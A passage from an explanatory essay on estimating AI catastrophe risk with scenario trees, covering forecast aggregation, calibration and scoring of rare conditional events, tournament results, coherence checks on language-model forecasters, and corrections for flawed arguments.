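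The low totals appear because high answers can't make up for a very low one. Six stages at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. If one stage falls to 10%, the total is 0.8%, and raising another to 100% raises it only to 1.3%. There is a good chance that at least one of six random draws is very low.

Drawing each stage's probability separately mixes different forecasters' answers in the same tree. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% to each of six stages and another gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are 0.0001% and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer draws each stage from either of them at random, the mean overall probability is only 2.6%, and most of the trees it creates match neither forecaster's views.

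Bates recognised that the method fails if the stages are correlated, and checked by multiplying each respondent's own answers instead.

| Survey answers | Arithmetic mean of totals | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage from a random person | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own stages | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each forecaster's tree whole nearly doubles the arithmetic mean, as it did for Carlsmith's reviewers. The 9.7% can be calculated without the simulation, since the mean product of independent draws equals the product of the mean answers at each stage. The 1.6% is sensitive to outliers. It rose to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each stage.

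The main objection to the geometric mean of odds is that a decision needs the arithmetic mean. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 35%. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is 18%, so about 180 out of 1,000 civilisations in this position would suffer a catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds gives 6.9%, and anyone who used it to decide how much to spend on protection would prepare for 69 catastrophes instead of 180. Bates's own results have the same problem. About 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of at least 50%, so these worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the arithmetic mean, which is more than the headline figure for all the worlds.

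Bates replied that the spread should change what people do, and that no single average was the point of the essay. He is right about the spread if people can learn more before they act. Suppose a house has either safe wiring, with a 1% chance of fire each year, or bad wiring, with a 50% chance. An owner who can't find out which it has should insure it based on the average, but one who can find out should call an electrician first, because the best choice is to do very little if the wiring is safe and to replace it if it is bad.

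Bates concluded that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, especially on whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power. But the spread of opinions in a survey can differ from the range of risk levels that research might reveal. All 42 respondents might give 50% because they think the outcome is a matter of luck, or because they think it depends on a fact that researchers could discover next year. Their answers would be the same in both cases, but the research would be worth paying for only in the second.

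## Calibration when most branches never happen

Someone who gives a probability of rain every day soon has a record that anyone can check. If it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, those forecasts were calibrated. Scenario trees don't produce a record like this, because only one path through a tree can happen and most of its conditional probabilities are never tested.

### Scoring a branch when its condition occurs

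Nobody can score a forecast of U given c unless c happens. If 100 such questions have unrelated conditions with a 2% chance each, about two will be scored, and there is a 13% chance that none will. Collecting 50 scores would take about 2,500 questions. A forecaster competing for a prize also has little reason to spend a day on a question that has a 98% chance of never being scored.

Late stages of a path are especially hard to score. Carlsmith's original numbers give a 5.4% chance of reaching the last of his six stages. By then humanity would have lost power, so it seems unlikely that anyone would be scoring forecasts, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to do so.

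Metaculus (2023) uses "conditional pairs", in which users forecast the same outcome with and without some earlier event. In its worked example, the earlier event was the search engine Bing reaching 5% of the market by March 2024, and the outcome was the value of Alphabet, Google's owner, falling below $1 trillion by 2025. Users gave the outcome a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't. If Bing falls short, Metaculus ignores the 56% and scores the 44% like any other forecast. Every pair therefore produces a score eventually, but when the earlier event is rare, the score is nearly always for the branch where it didn't happen.

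### How the scores add up along a path

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. Taking logarithms of the chain rule gives

log P(A) + log P(B|A) + log P(C|A and B) = log P(A and B and C).

Scores assigned as each stage is reached therefore add up to the score of the whole path. Suppose a forecaster gives three stages probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%.

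| What happens | Stage scores, in bits | Total | Probability of this path | Score of the path as one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not A | −1 | −1 | 50% | −1 |
| A, then not B | −1, −0.32 | −1.32 | 40% | −1.32 |
| A and B, then not C | −1, −2.32, −0.15 | −3.47 | 9% | −3.47 |
| All three | −1, −2.32, −3.32 | −6.64 | 1% | −6.64 |

A researcher can therefore start scoring a tree decades before its last stage without changing the final result. The Brier score doesn't have this property. In the second row, the squared errors for the two stages add up to 0.29, but the squared error for the path as a single event is 0.36.

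Adding scores doesn't help with stages that the world never reaches. Suppose two forecasters both give war a 10% chance and catastrophe without war a 0.5% chance, but the first gives catastrophe after a war a 5% chance and the second gives it 50%. Their logarithmic scores for the path will be identical unless there is a war. Scoring only their total probabilities of catastrophe, 0.95% and 5.45%, would put the first forecaster ahead after a peaceful century without a catastrophe, even though that century contained no evidence about what a war would have done.

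### Good calibration on common events

Testing calibration takes many questions, even for common events. Bosse and colleagues point out that each question shows only whether the event happened, not how likely it was. A researcher needs about 180 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, that events forecast at 60% really happen 70% of the time. If the questions are correlated, the researcher needs more.

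For rare events, a record with no surprises proves little.

| True frequency | Chance that none of 100 independent events happens | Chance that none of 1,000 happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Suppose 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster gives each event a probability of 1%, and another gives 0.01%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the overconfident forecaster gets a nearly perfect total log score of −0.014 bits and the correct one gets −1.45 bits.

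A forecaster's good record on elections and oil prices may show that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, but it doesn't show whether their 0.1% estimates should be 1%.

Good calibration on single events doesn't show that a forecaster is well calibrated on combinations of them either. In the earlier example of five risks with a shared cause, a forecaster who treated the risks as independent could be perfectly calibrated on each one and still underestimate the chance of three or more occurring by a factor of 16.

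### Nearer-term indicators

Instead of waiting until 2100, researchers can score forecasts of earlier events that are related to the outcome. In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute posted on Metaculus the ultimate question from the study by McCaslin and colleagues, along with the four indicators described earlier and a conditional pair for each indicator.

As of December 2026, no public report shows that any of the four indicators has resolved, or how far forecasts of them moved during the year. An indicator can resolve "yes" at any time but can resolve "no" only at its deadline, which is 2030 for two of them and 2050 for the others. Once an indicator resolves, the forecast of it can be scored, but the forecast of extinction given that answer stays open until 2100.

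The main objection to indicators is that they test the early part of a tree, while people may disagree mostly about the later part. Someone can correctly predict that developers will have to shut down a power-seeking AI system and still be badly wrong about that event's lift. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

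### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which also helped the overconfident forecaster described above.

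Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

The participants expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI. For example, superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

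| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

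The experts gave each of these outcomes a higher probability. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But faster progress in AI raises scores on every test, so the outcomes share a cause and the evidence is much weaker than that. To measure its strength properly, the Institute would have needed forecasts of all four outcomes happening together.

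The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't support a claim that the better forecasters were more optimistic or more pessimistic. They also don't show that near-term skill is irrelevant, because thirty-eight questions are a small sample and many of them concerned subjects, such as carbon capture, that have little to do with extinction.

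The experts' better forecasts on AI also don't settle the dispute about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, participants answered a further question that assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, and Hadshar gives the respondents' medians.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

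The comparison is rough, because the second question didn't specify the cause of extinction. Still, most of the disagreement remains even if everyone assumes that AGI arrives. Faster progress than the superforecasters expected is a reason for them to raise their estimates, but it is only weak evidence about whether 1% or 6% is the better number once AGI exists.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The results will show whether forecasts five to eight years ahead are better evidence of long-run judgment than the shorter ones were.

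### Coherence checks

Probabilities for related events must be consistent with each other, and a researcher can check this without waiting to see whether the events happen. Suppose someone gives war a 10% chance and catastrophe after a war a 5% chance, but puts the chance of both at 2% instead of the 0.5% those figures imply. If this person will bet at those odds, a trader can make a guaranteed profit. Each contract below pays $1 if its event happens, and the figures are the trader's gains and losses in cents.

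| The trader's bet | No war | War, no catastrophe | War and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a contract on war and catastrophe for 2 cents | +2 | +2 | −98 |
| Buy a contract on catastrophe for 5 cents, with a refund if there is no war | 0 | −5 | +95 |
| Buy one-twentieth of a contract on war for 0.5 cents | −0.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Total | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used rules of probability to test language models on forecasting questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten checks and measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. The ten include the chain rule for two events, the chain rule for three, and the law of total probability.

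A model failed an example if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% probability and its negation 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the two-event chain rule on 41% of the examples from forecasting sites and 66% of those based on news articles. For the three-event chain rule, the rates were 30% and 54%.

Models that broke the chain rule more badly also tended to make less accurate forecasts. The correlation between violations of the two-event chain rule and the Brier score was 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on those from the news. For the simpler rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 100%, the figures were 0.60 and −0.36, possibly because the chain rule is harder to satisfy by accident. A model that assigns 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails the chain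 rule, because 50% × 50% is 25%. The sample of models was small, though, and more capable models may be better at both forecasting and obeying the chain rule.

A set of probabilities can pass coherence checks and still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's forecasts by treating inconsistencies among them as trading opportunities. The forecasts became more consistent under the rules used for the correction, but not reliably more accurate.

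Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) explain some of this with a later experiment in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They took forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with access to news searches, generated related questions for each forecast, and compared ways of reconciling the answers.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations when exclusive outcomes should sum to 100% |
|---|---|---|
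| Move the numbers to a nearby consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a second model to reconcile the numbers, using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |

Moving the numbers, much like the adjustments for groups in the last section, removed every inconsistency but improved accuracy less than asking ten times. The trained model was the most accurate, but its gain fell to 2.7% without the written reasoning. If numbers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, and the reasons behind them help to identify which. The experiment did not test conditional probabilities, so the method might work differently on a scenario tree.

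Newer models do better on some rules. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that they committed the conjunction fallacy on 0% to 10% of the English examples. The same models failed about 30% of the time on a test of whether probabilities moved in the right direction as a "dose" increased. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained on forecasting. The training reduced the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the model's inconsistencies by 15% overall on a set of questions from Paleka and colleagues that resolve by 2028, but the model got worse at the negation check.

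*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models on the law of total probability. Each model read some records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate conversations, it estimated the probabilities of an outcome, of each possible cause, and of the outcome given each cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, direct estimates of the outcome's probability differed from the totals implied by their other answers by less than two percentage points on average. The weaker models had larger gaps, especially when the evidence was verbal and the outcome required several things to be true. On those problems, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was equivalent to the difference between 50% and 69%.

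Every model's direct estimates were less accurate where the gap between them and the tree's total was larger, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Neither method was always more accurate. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers were far apart, the tree's total was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct estimate had the smaller average error. A gap is therefore a reason to look for a mistake, but not a reason to prefer the tree. All of Potash's outcomes had true probabilities between 10% and 90%, so the results may not apply to rare catastrophes.

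*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally break the rules of probability when they update on new evidence, but do much better if they can reason at length and run code. Dividing the branches among forecasters is a bigger danger. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives examples in which different models each estimated one branch of the same split. Their probabilities for which party would win the 2026 election for governor of New York summed to 134%, and those for the number of international health emergencies in 2026 summed to 71%. The same thing can happen when a team gives each branch of a catastrophe tree to a different specialist.

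### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reward careful work on questions that won't resolve for decades, if ever. The organiser puts skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and pays each person for getting close to the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly should do the same.

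Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can also produce stable outcomes in which nobody works carefully. Suppose three people win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues argue that the low-effort outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work, and expects careful work to lead everyone to the same answer. Forecasters might also ignore a good source that they think the other group hasn't seen. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the source, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

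To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York. One group competed to be closest to the truth, another competed to be closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a third had no reward for accuracy. The first two groups had almost the same median error (−0.53 and −0.52 on a standardised scale, where lower is better), and the third did worse (−0.34). When the researchers scored people's full ranges instead of their central estimates, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting the truth.

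This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction by 2100, because effort can't replace feedback that nobody has ever had. In a second study by the same researchers, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' overall median for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by late September. Skilled groups can agree without being right, because they may read the same sources and share the same mistaken assumptions.

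The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. Hadshar reports that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The corresponding figures for experts were 0.24% and 3%, though the best fifth of experts was only five people.

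Superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting *other superforecasters*, and the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may have scored well partly because they knew each other's opinions. Until someone shows that reciprocal scores predict accuracy over decades, they shouldn't carry much weight in choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

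### The chance that the calculation is wrong

If no record can confirm a tiny probability, its credibility depends on the argument behind it, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which calculates a one-in-a-billion risk really gives the risk *on the condition that its argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the law of total probability gives

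P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening if it does. The branch where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the flawed branch contributes 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation ten times more precise would hardly change the answer.

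A 0.1% chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

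To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues split the argument into the background theory (T), the model built from it (M) and the calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

If these have probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the chance of at least one flaw is 2.1%. With the same 0.1% risk given a flaw, the probability of catastrophe is at least 1 in 48,000. For scenario trees, the model is probably the weakest of the three, because it includes the choice of branches and any assumption of independence.

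The correction matters only for extreme probabilities. With the original 0.1% figures, an estimate of 10% would barely change, but the lowest of the eight London estimates from March 2022 would rise about 20,000-fold, from 0.000000005% to about 0.0001%.

When an estimate is moderate, a mistake could make the true probability lower as well as higher. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room below it and a great deal above it, so allowing for mistakes raises it. The same reasoning lowers estimates that are extremely close to 100%.

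A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows P(X|not A), and the answer depends almost entirely on it. Ord and colleagues' 0.1% is only an illustration. A reasonable choice is the probability someone would give without having seen the argument, which may be tiny too. For example, the chance that a fair coin lands heads 30 times in a row is about one in a billion, and an arithmetic error in calculating that chance wouldn't make such a run likely. For a new technology, people have much less reason to think the risk would still be small if the safety argument failed.

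Ord and colleagues recommend looking for a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 0.1% chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, both fail with a probability of one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% when both fail, the remaining risk from mistakes is one in a billion. But two trees aren't independent if the people who built them read the same papers and drew the same branches. If a tenth of the flaws are shared, as in the reactor example with a beta of 0.1, both arguments fail about once in 10,000 cases, and the risk from mistakes is one in 10 million, a hundred times higher.
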